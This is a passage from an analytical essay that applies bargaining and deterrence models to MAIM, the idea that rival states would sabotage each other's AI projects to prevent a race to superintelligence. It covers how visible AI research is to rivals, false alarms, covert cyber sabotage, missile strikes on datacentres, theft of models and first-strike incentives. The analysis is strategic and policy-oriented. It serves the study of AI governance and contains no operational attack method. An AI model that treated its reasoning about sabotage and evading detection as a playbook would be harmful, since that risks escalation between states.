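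### Why the models disagree

Tan's result holds only while each state assumes that its rival will deploy if it does not. In the example with V = 100, a state sure that its rival would hold off would lose 130 by deploying and nothing by holding off, so it would hold off too. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while deployment was still far away. But a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe AI of its own.

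Roussel and colleagues let each state respond to what its rival does, and they give the cautious state a chance of winning. In the top row of the table, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time, and when it does, nobody loses control. A high enough C can therefore make a state pause even when its rival races. As the cautious state's chance of winning falls towards zero, the C needed rises without limit, which reproduces Tan's result.

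That chance may be an overestimate. A state that stopped work would not win anything, and nobody knows whether care could reduce the risk to zero. If neither side built superintelligence, the leading state would also lose the chance of a victory that is still possible in the model. The moratorium model is therefore most convincing for near-equals early in a race, when each can check that the other has stopped. Tan's model is more convincing at the end, when a state cannot stop its rival and expects it to deploy within weeks.

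Neither model includes the option of attacking a rival's project, which MAIM depends on. In Tan's example, a state that could reliably block its rival's deployment, and then held back itself, would avoid an expected loss of 200. It should therefore be willing to accept losses of up to 200 from the sabotage and any retaliation. If D were 10,000, the limit would be 2,000. So a danger that doesn't slow a state's own project can still give it a strong reason to sabotage its rival's.

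## Can the threat of attack stop a rival whose research is hard to see?

Unlike economic growth, recursive self-improvement would begin only if someone decided to start it, and Powell's model leaves that decision out. Debs and Monteiro (2013) modelled this kind of decision in *Known Unknowns* and found that the threat of attack keeps the peace when a rival can see what a state is building, but often fails when it can't.

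In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short account of their theory, Kocher writes that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war almost always come from a decision to arm. Japan and Germany gained on the United States economically in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military, and Washington never saw them as security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States at all, yet a nuclear weapon would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

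### A project in plain sight

A two-year version of the earlier harvest example illustrates the model. One state, the builder, can start a weapons project, and the other, the watcher, can attack. The harvest is worth 100 a year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of this year's harvest and leave each side with 40. The project costs the builder 4 and would raise what the builder could win by force from 40 to 80, starting next year. An attack this year would stop the project.

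The watcher sets the terms of peace, so it gives the builder exactly what the builder could get by fighting. The watcher's payoffs are as follows.

| What the watcher does | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Keeps the peace while the builder arms | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Keeps the peace and the builder does not arm | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The watcher will therefore attack the builder if it arms and not otherwise, as deterrence requires. A builder that could arm undisturbed would spend 4 and gain 40. But if it knows the watcher will see the project and attack, it would only lose the 4, so it doesn't start and there is no war.

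In general, let G be what arming would transfer from the watcher to the builder (40 here), C what the watcher gives up this year by attacking (60 − 40 = 20), and k the cost of the project. The builder would like to arm if G > k, and the watcher will attack if G > C. When both conditions hold and the project is visible, the result is peace, however large G is. A larger G makes the threat of attack more believable. If the project promised the builder complete dominance, the watcher would get only 60 in total by waiting, so it would have more reason to attack.

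This is the best formal case for MAIM. In Powell's model a very large shift in power causes war, but here it gives the watcher such a clear reason to attack that the builder never starts, so the watcher never has to carry out the threat. The result also supports the preference of Hendrycks and colleagues for forms of sabotage with a low C, which make an attack worthwhile. If an attack risked nuclear retaliation and C rose above G, the builder would arm openly and the watcher would tolerate it. The model also assumes that an attack always works.

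### What happens in the dark

Debs and Monteiro then let the watcher miss things. Let v be the chance that it catches a project in time. If it attacked only when it had proof, the builder would expect to gain (1 − v)G − k by trying. Deterrence therefore holds only if

v ≥ 1 − k/G.

In the example, the watcher must catch 90% of projects.

Below that threshold, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the builder always armed, the watcher would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the builder never armed, the watcher would never attack without proof, and arming in secret would pay. In equilibrium, each side keeps the other guessing. The builder arms with probability

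q = 1 / [v + (1 − v)G/C],

and a watcher that has seen nothing keeps the peace with probability

r = k / [(1 − v)G].

These formulas give the following results for the harvest example.

| Chance of catching a secret project (v) | Builder arms | Watcher attacks without proof | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks that hit a state that wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
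| 50% | 67% | 80% | 87% | 31% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 10% |
| 90% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | None occur |

Better surveillance makes attacks rarer and less often mistaken, but most of the benefit comes when it reaches the threshold that secures peace. Below that threshold, better surveillance makes secret projects more common, because a government that sees nothing feels safer and attacks less readily. The chances of war in the table are high because the project costs only 4. If it cost 20, catching half of all projects would be enough for peace, and the chance of an attack with no surveillance would fall from 90% to 50%. Governments don't decide at random whether to attack, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the percentages.

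A watcher without proof attacks when it thinks the chance of a hidden project is more than C/G, which in the example is 20/40, or one half. If a state would lose only 1% as much from launching a covert cyberattack as from a rival's recursion, it would have reason to attack whenever it put that chance above 1%. This is a problem for MAIM, because the small loss that makes the threat of sabotage credible also makes it hard for a rival to avoid sabotage by behaving well.

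In a longer version of the model, an attack stops the builder from arming for a fixed number of years, and then the problem returns. The longer the delay, the weaker the suspicion needed to justify an attack. Builders respond by arming less often, but the watcher must still attack without proof just as often to deter them, so a larger share of its attacks hit states that were doing nothing. Suppose the harvest example repeats every year, with δ = 0.9 and half of all projects escaping notice. If an attack delays the builder by one year, the builder starts a secret project about 8% of the time. If the delay is five years, it does so less than 3% of the time, and the share of attacks that are mistaken rises from 92% to 97%.

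The watcher could instead pay the builder not to arm. But an attack would save the watcher those payments for as long as its effects lasted, so larger payments make attacking more tempting. Debs and Monteiro show that such a deal can fail even when both states are very patient.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the theory at length to the American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not have one. In the model's terms, Iraq's restraint could not protect it from attack because the United States could not see that restraint. A government needs little proof to attack if it expects few losses from a war and fears a large shift in power.

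A reader's comment on Kocher's post quotes another political scientist, David Lake, who asked where the uncertainty was, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is right, the invasion was a misjudgement rather than a calculated gamble, and the theory describes Iraq less accurately. It would also be more worrying in general, because the watcher in the model knows exactly how likely it is to be wrong, and officials who are wrongly certain will attack innocent states more often than the formulas predict. Iraq was also far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so an American government would need much more confidence to attack China.

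### From false alarms to mistaken attacks

In the model, the watcher can miss a project but never sees one that isn't there. Real intelligence services make both errors. Suppose a rival starts a secret recursion in one year out of 20. A state's spies catch 90% of real projects, and they also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when there is nothing to find. Over 1,000 such years:

- there are 50 real projects, which set off 45 alarms;
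- there are 950 innocent years, which set off 95 alarms.

So 95 of the 140 alarms, or 68%, are false. A state that attacked at every alarm would hit an innocent rival about twice for every real project it stopped. This policy might still be rational. The chance of a real project after an alarm is 32%, so under the C/G rule the state gains by attacking if it would lose less from the attack than 32% of what it would lose to a recursion.

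If the state waited for a second, independent source with the same error rates to confirm the first, only 19% of its attacks would be mistaken, but it would miss 19% of real projects instead of 10%. Two agencies studying the same datacentre may also make the same mistake, and then the second report adds little.

Successful deterrence increases the share of alarms that are false. If rivals started secret projects in only one year out of 100, there would be nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 92% would be false. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that faces a 90% risk of attack if it starts a recursion still faces a 10% risk if it doesn't.

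### Waiting until the last moment

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the watcher has one chance to act before the weapon arrives. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) lets the watcher observe a programme for years. Unless the two states have reached a deal, the watcher does best to tolerate the programme until success seems imminent and then attack. The builder always invests because it knows the watcher won't attack a young programme. The result can be a surprise weapon, a crisis or a mistaken war, depending on when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out.

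Their appendix shows how suspicion grows while nothing happens. A programme first has to reach an advanced stage, with probability e each year, and can then succeed with probability l each year. After n years without news, the watcher's estimate that the programme is in the advanced stage is

eS / (1 + eS), where S = a + a² + … + aⁿ and a = (1 − l)/(1 − e).

With e = 20% and l = 30%, the estimate is 15% after one silent year, 32% after three and 41% after five. It eventually levels off at 58%. A watcher that attacks once its estimate reaches 30% would wait three years. If it learned before then that the programme was still in its early stage, its estimate would drop to zero and the wait would start again.

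The estimate levels off because Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know at once if the builder acquired nuclear weapons, so each year without that news reassures the watcher. An AI's self-improvement might succeed without any visible event like a nuclear test. Without that reassurance, the watcher's estimate that the programme had left its early stage would be 67% after five silent years and would keep rising towards 100%.

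Nuclear history fits the prediction about timing. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises the paper's data on 219 cases. Preventive attacks were rare, occurring in about 6% of cases in which intelligence estimates put a nuclear programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

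Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. A watcher that knows a programme has made little progress may relax, and the builder may then succeed before the watcher looks again.

This prediction is less hopeful for MAIM than Debs and Monteiro's. It implies that a rival would start automating its research and continue until its neighbours became alarmed. A state can tolerate waiting if the last stage takes years, as it usually does with nuclear weapons. If the last stage of a recursion took only months, the state might have to attack during the early stage, when its evidence was weakest. Kreps, in the same 2025 collection as Fearon, draws attention to this ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives.

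### What a rival could see of a recursion

Outsiders can observe the physical and commercial side of AI much better than the research.

| Sign | What a rival can learn from outside | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentres and power supply | Size, location and rate of construction | What the chips are computing |
| Spending on computing | Rough totals for large companies | How much goes to research and how much to serving customers |
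| Released models | What they can do in tests | Stronger models kept inside the laboratory |
| Automation of research | Whatever the laboratory publishes | How much people still contribute |
| New algorithms | Published or copied methods | Methods still in use only inside the laboratory |

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A foreign government could tell from such spending that something large was under way, but a company would also need more chips if its products were selling well.

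AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) makes the fullest case that MAIM requires more from intelligence services than they can provide. In one example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, but American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead, and the United States sabotages a harmless project. In the opposite error, analysts miss a new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. The essay cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than American companies did, partly thanks to better algorithms.

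Anthropic has since supplied stronger evidence for this objection. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that computing power was a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders assumed. He expected progress to speed up further as AI did more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much.

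A red line at 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed some of the year's leading models. Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform a run of 10²⁶ operations and 29 days to perform one of 10²⁵. The smaller run would be much easier to hide among a datacentre's ordinary work.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong calls the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another contributor replies that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. Hidden software progress may also need large computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large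 ones, so researchers can't discover everything on a small, secret cluster. Davidson thinks this would probably not slow recursive self-improvement much. Chips are still worth watching, but a rival that counted them would learn more about what a laboratory could attempt than about how much progress it had made.

Better measures exist, but mostly inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures, and noted that laboratories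 rarely share such data. A hostile government would have to trust the published figures or steal the laboratories' internal data.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI companies are easy to spy on, v could be high despite what satellites miss. But an intelligence service might read every message in a laboratory and still not know whether a recursion had begun, because the messages would need interpreting. METR had far better access to Anthropic than a spy could count on, and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to automating research are becoming harder to measure.

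Faster research is even harder to detect. Suppose spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would catch a two-year project 92% of the time, which is just enough to deter the builder in the harvest example. They would catch a one-year project 72% of the time and a six-month project only 47% of the time. Deterrence could therefore fail because research sped up, even if spying was as good as before.

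AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which a state may attack first because it thinks its rival is about to attack its AI project, and the rival, expecting this, may attack even earlier. This danger of preemption adds to the preventive motive, and it would be greatest if the first attack could disable the other side's means of sabotage.

### Trading power instead of fighting over it

A state that can choose whether to rise can also agree to limit its rise. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proves that in a simple model with complete information, shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. The rising state gives up enough weapons or resources that its rival has no reason to attack. It doesn't have to promise to behave well later, because it will be too weak to do otherwise.

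States have often restrained their own military growth. In the eighteenth century, France kept its fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States stopped building what would have been the world's most powerful battle fleet, and the treaty required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks many more cases go unnoticed, because states quietly refrain from building what would alarm their neighbours.

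Several conditions that make such bargains fail apply to AI. A state can't hand over knowledge or forget it. Some capabilities come in one large step, as with a first nuclear weapon, so the rising state can only concede too much or too little. Many sources of power also produce wealth. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours, and a country that gave up AI chips would lose much of their civilian value too.

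In response to the first difficulty, Chadefaux argues that knowledge rarely produces power without material resources, so a state can offset its knowledge by giving up more of those resources. He suggests that power might follow a formula such as MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material resources and I is immaterial ones. If both matter equally (a = 0.5), a state whose algorithms became ten times better could keep its power unchanged by giving up 90% of its chips. If algorithms matter much more (a = 0.2), it would have to give up all but one in every 10,000 chips. So the more AI progress depends on algorithms, the less a bargain over chips can achieve.

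### Whether openness would help

Any such bargain would also need inspections. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive inspection.

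Daley argues that evidence that reassures a rival about an AI project often also reveals valuable secrets. Anthropic faced this problem on a small scale when it redacted parts of METR's assessment, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A foreign inspector would want the same evidence and might work for a government running its own AI project. Hardware that proves how a chip has been used without revealing the training method could reduce this problem.

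In the Debs and Monteiro model, a state that has decided not to arm would want to prove it. Daley thinks two AI powers might accept limited monitoring to avoid surprises, but only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected such a monopoly would be worse off if it warned its rival. States that believe in a decisive advantage are therefore less willing to let rivals see their research, and deterrence depends on that visibility.

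Openness could even make the race itself more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that each divide their effort between speed and safety. One state's chance of beating the other is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where its lead is the difference in performance and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. With m = 20, it gives 98%.

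When two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, and both can be more careful. If they are close, they cut back sharply on safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger in most races, so public information usually lowers the risk of disaster. When small leads are highly decisive, the second effect is larger and secrecy is safer. Many advocates of MAIM expect this second kind of race, between near-equals for a prize that a small lead could win. But neither state can attack the other in the model, so it doesn't show whether a more reliable threat of sabotage would make up for the cuts to safety.

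## Can limited sabotage take the place of war?

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. It disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack, bombed the reactor and stopped there. In the bargaining models discussed so far, a state that fears a rival's rise can only go to war or accept it, but MAIM depends on options in between, like Israel's strike.

In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) uses the title term for these options, which weaken a rising state through limited conflict without a full war. Many scholars and officials regard hassling as destabilising because a small operation can escalate by mistake. Schram shows that it can also prevent a preventive war by reducing a power shift to a size that the declining state can tolerate.

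### How hassling can keep the peace

Suppose two evenly matched states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each. One state, the builder, has a project that will raise its chance of winning a later war by t percentage points. The other, the watcher, sets the terms of peace. If the watcher lets the project finish, it will have to give the builder 40 + t, which leaves it with 60 − t. When t is above 20, that is less than the 40 it would get from fighting now, so it goes to war.

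Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, lets the watcher take h points off the builder's rise at a cost of h²/F, where F measures how good its tools are. Each extra point costs more than the last. The watcher does best to stop at h = F/2, which leaves it F/4 better off than if it had simply accepted the rise. The largest rise it will tolerate is therefore

20 + F/4.

With F = 20, the watcher removes 10 points at a cost of 5, and it tolerates a rise of up to 25 points. Without hassling, a 23-point project would have led to war and left each side with 40. With hassling, the watcher gets 42 and the builder 53. (The formulas are Schram's, and the figures are new.)

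*Hassling as Money Burning* gives a different reason why low-level conflict can prevent a full war. If the skirmishing would continue even after a full war, winning that war would be worth less, so the declining state has less to gain by starting it.

The best argument for limited sabotage of AI projects is that if a state can easily slow a rival's recursive self-improvement, it may not need to bomb anything.

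### When better tools make things worse

The builder's project had a fixed size in that example, but a real builder chooses how far to go. If it knew the watcher's tools exactly, it would choose the largest rise the watcher would tolerate. The watcher would then end up with 40, the same as if it had fought, no matter how good its tools were.

The watcher does better only if the builder is unsure about the watcher's tools. Syria could see Israel's aircraft and knew about its earlier raids, but it probably did not know that Israel could disable its air defences. Suppose the builder thinks there is an 80% chance that the watcher's tools are strong rather than weak. The watcher then publicly upgrades its hassling forces, which adds much more to strong tools than to weak ones.

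| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise tolerated with weak tools | 25 points | 26 points |
| Largest rise tolerated with strong tools | 27 points | 33 points |
| Project the builder chooses | 25 points | 33 points |
| Chance of war | 0% | 20% |
| Payoff to a watcher with strong tools | 42 | 40 |

Before the upgrade, the builder gains little by going from 25 points to 27, and it risks war if the tools turn out to be weak. It expects 51.8 from the safe project and 50.4 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. After the upgrade, it expects 42.8 from the safe project and 45.6 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one, which Schram calls emboldening. The upgrade therefore makes war more likely, even though it improves the watcher's means of avoiding war.

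An upgrade can also hurt the watcher by making its limit easier to predict. Suppose the watcher is equally likely to have strong or weak tools, and the largest rise it will tolerate is 25 or 30 points, depending on which it has. The upgrade raises these limits to 28 and 31, so the builder now knows almost exactly how far it can go. It moves from 25 points to 28 with no risk of war, and the payoff to a watcher with strong tools falls from 45 to 43.

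Schram thinks emboldening helps explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq. In 1998 the United States had responded to his obstruction with Operation Desert Fox, which lasted four days and left him in power. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about showing his weaknesses to Iran. He may have explained himself selectively after his defeat, but recordings from inside the regime support his account. In one, an adviser told him that the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops. Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at limited strikes.

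Better sabotage tools don't always backfire, since Schram notes that if a state could ruin every project at almost no cost, its rivals might stop paying for projects they expected to lose. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes the builder's project is free. Frontier AI is very expensive, which helps the case for MAIM, but governments have accepted heavy costs for weapons they thought essential. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass and leaves to pay for a nuclear bomb.

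MAIM's supporters want states to make their threats clear while keeping their best methods secret. Schram's results suggest that this could go wrong if a rival concludes that sabotage is the worst it will suffer.

### What a delay is worth

In Schram's model, hassling permanently reduces how much power the builder gains. Sabotaging an AI project may only delay that gain, which is worth much less to the saboteur.

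Suppose a rival is about to become dominant, which would leave a state with nothing. Sabotage has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it buys two years, and in each of them the state keeps half of a harvest worth 1. With δ = 0.95, those years are worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.975 = 0.585 on average. But there is also a chance r that it escalates into a war whose outcome is 10 units worse than subjugation. Sabotage pays if

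(1 − r) × 0.585 > 10r,

which holds while r is below about 6%.

A loss of ten units equals ten years of the whole harvest, which may be too low an estimate for a nuclear war. The whole harvest for all time is worth 20 units, so the right-hand column below describes a state for which escalation is worse than subjugation by as much as subjugation is worse than having everything.

| Delay if sabotage works | Highest acceptable chance of escalation if it is 10 units worse than subjugation | The same if it is 20 units worse |
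|---|---|---|
| One year | 3% | 1% |
| Two years | 6% | 3% |
| Five years | 12% | 6% |
| Ten years | 19% | 11% |
| For good | 38% | 23% |

A state could sabotage the project again each time it recovered, but with a 60% chance of success each time, the state would succeed only 1.5 times on average before its first failure, for an average total delay of three years. Making several attempts within the same two years would help more. With four independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 97%, and the state could stop as soon as one worked, provided it could tell.

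How the state uses the delay matters more than how often it attacks. If it uses a two-year delay to catch up or to negotiate inspections, the rival may never become dominant, and the bottom row of the table applies.

### The objection that sabotage only delays

In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that sabotage can only cause delay. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to the last sound version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. It would also be hard to destroy enough of a rival's scattered computing power with missiles.

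Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and Abecassis had yet to see even physical strikes halt AI development. Such games mainly show what their designers and players believe about sabotage, since nobody has tried it on this scale.

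If sabotage cannot reliably stop a rival's AI project, a state must also threaten to punish the rival by attacking targets other than AI. Strategists generally consider denial, which here means stopping the project, more stable than punishment. Abecassis therefore thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would drift towards the most dangerous step on its escalation ladder.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its AI project. The state would lose the project whether it halted the work itself or was sabotaged, so it might as well try. This argument is correct only if a state that holds back gets no share of the benefits of AI.

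Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answer both criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. States could push the rival towards safer methods by threatening the riskiest ones in particular. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

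This reply lowers the standard MAIM has to meet, from preventing a recursion to slowing it and making it safer. Sabotage can probably do that. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out what the state would do next if a rival kept going. The state would then face the choice in Powell's model between war and submission, though they doubt that any rival would go so far.

Abecassis also thinks a red line at full recursion comes too late. An AI that writes software by itself is already close to one that does AI research, so a rival could avoid causing alarm until shortly before it gained a decisive advantage. It could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect inspections to help and would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when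 to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If those projections prove wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, the United States has never defined precisely which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has shut down its power grid.

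The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because the automation of research has no moment as recognisable as a national blackout, which would be obvious even if nobody had said beforehand how large an outage would cross the red line. Outsiders can also see little of the research. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to observe. States would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least get them later.

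### Would a government take the risk?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that several of these conditions matter only for retaliation, and that a state that disables a project before it succeeds does not need to survive an attack first. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a rival even if it could never prove who was responsible.

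*Superintelligence Strategy* presents it as an advantage of covert sabotage that the victim may blame bad luck. That is right if the aim is to deny the rival a working AI, since a ruined training run is equally useless whoever ruined it. But the paper also recommends small attacks as warnings, to show how seriously the attacker takes the rival's project. A warning works only if the rival knows that someone attacked it, and preferably who did. A state that wants to send one therefore has to give up some of the deniability that makes sabotage safe.

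Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's most serious objection is that the rival could deter the sabotage. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American datacentre would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They would also have to be very sure that domination was coming before attacking, and most people still regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a datacentre as an outrage.

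Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that it is already the job of intelligence agencies to spy on rivals' technology and of military hackers to prepare to disrupt it. This makes it likely that the means of sabotage will exist, but it is weaker evidence that a president or general secretary would order their use, because whoever gives the order has to accept the risk of escalation.

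The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this better describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. This matters because a victim that sees its own project as defensive is more likely to retaliate.

A rival could also steal the leading AI. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do so under present security, which would keep it close behind the United States. An advocate of MAIM who commented on their essay counts theft as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft also destroys nothing, so it may be the option least likely to start a war. But it doesn't reduce the danger that someone will lose control of the AI, since two states would then have it.

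Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack a threatening project even without a doctrine, and that escalation ladders and inspections could only help. They are right to compare MAIM with a race that has no such rules. *Against racing to AGI* similarly treats carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, alongside international cooperation. But a doctrine could add to the danger if it led governments to see sabotage as normal and safe before they had agreed on any of the rules.

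### Stokes's proposal

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has asked the American government to plan for such a decision. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is near or already exists. Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants a diplomatic channel with China about AGI, better tracking of progress towards it, and preparations to copy or steal China's technology if China gets there first.

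Stokes considers what a "laggard state" might do to the leader's AI. It could use infiltrators or hackers, and he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He ranks military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (quoted in French translation in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*). Even so, he wants the government to plan for them.

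Stokes seems to disagree with Wildeford and Delaney about cyberattacks, but both sides could be right. The nuclear threat in the posture review concerned attacks that did great damage, whereas a spoiled training run kills nobody. The safest forms of sabotage may therefore also achieve the least.

Stokes's own view of AGI also weakens the case for a strike. He argues that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If he is right, the United States would lose less by letting China go first and would have more time to respond in other ways. An exercise could still be useful if it showed officials how little they would know when they had to decide.

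### The advantage of striking first

If each side can cripple the other's AI, each may also fear being second. Powell includes this in his model by letting the attacker's chance of winning rise by f. State A wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if B attacks. For peace to hold, A's share x must be at least what A could get by striking first, and the same must be true of B's share:

x ≥ (p + f)(1 − d) and 1 − x ≥ (1 − p + f)(1 − d).

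The two shares add up to 1, so no division satisfies both states if (1 + 2f)(1 − d) is more than 1. That is the same as

**2f(1 − d) > d.**

Suppose the states are evenly matched, f is 0.2 and war destroys a fifth of the stakes. Each state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it strikes first and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it strikes second. Each therefore needs at least 0.56 from a peaceful settlement to give up striking first, but that adds up to 1.12 and the stakes total only 1, so no settlement can satisfy both.

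This condition is the same as the one for preventive war, with 2f in place of Δ. Powell explains that the two are alike because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If the rival does, the state's probability of winning falls from p + f to p − f, a shift in power of 2f. So the problem can occur even when neither state is rising.

| Advantage of striking first (f) | War is rational if it destroys less than |
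|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 9% |
| 10 percentage points | 17% |
| 20 percentage points | 29% |
| 30 percentage points | 38% |

Nuclear deterrence is stable because a nuclear war would destroy almost everything and a state with a secure second-strike capability loses little of its power to retaliate by waiting. An exchange of sabotage would do much less damage. If it destroyed only 2% of the stakes, an advantage of just over one percentage point would satisfy the condition. This limited damage makes a threat of sabotage believable, but it also makes waiting risky.

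A round of sabotage, however, usually would not settle the dispute for good, as war does in Powell's model. The formula applies to AI only to the extent that the first strike decides who wins the race, which depends on what the victim has left. If its hackers and missiles can still disable the attacker's AI, both projects would be ruined and the attacker would gain little. But if a state relies on its best AI to carry out cyberattacks, an attack on its datacentres would also disarm it. The advantage of striking first would then grow as armed forces came to rely more on AI.

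### What hardening leaves

A state that fears sabotage will want to protect its project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening it in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because such hardening would remove the rival's milder options for sabotage first. The following example uses invented probabilities and keeps the earlier assumptions, with subjugation worth 0 and escalation worth −10.

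| Option | Chance of success | Delay | Chance of escalation | Value to the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of an open project | 60% | Two years | 2% | 0.37 |
| Covert sabotage of a hardened project | 10% | Two years | 2% | −0.10 |
| Missile strike | 80% | Two years | 15% | −0.84 |
| Missile strike | 80% | Six years | 15% | 0.30 |

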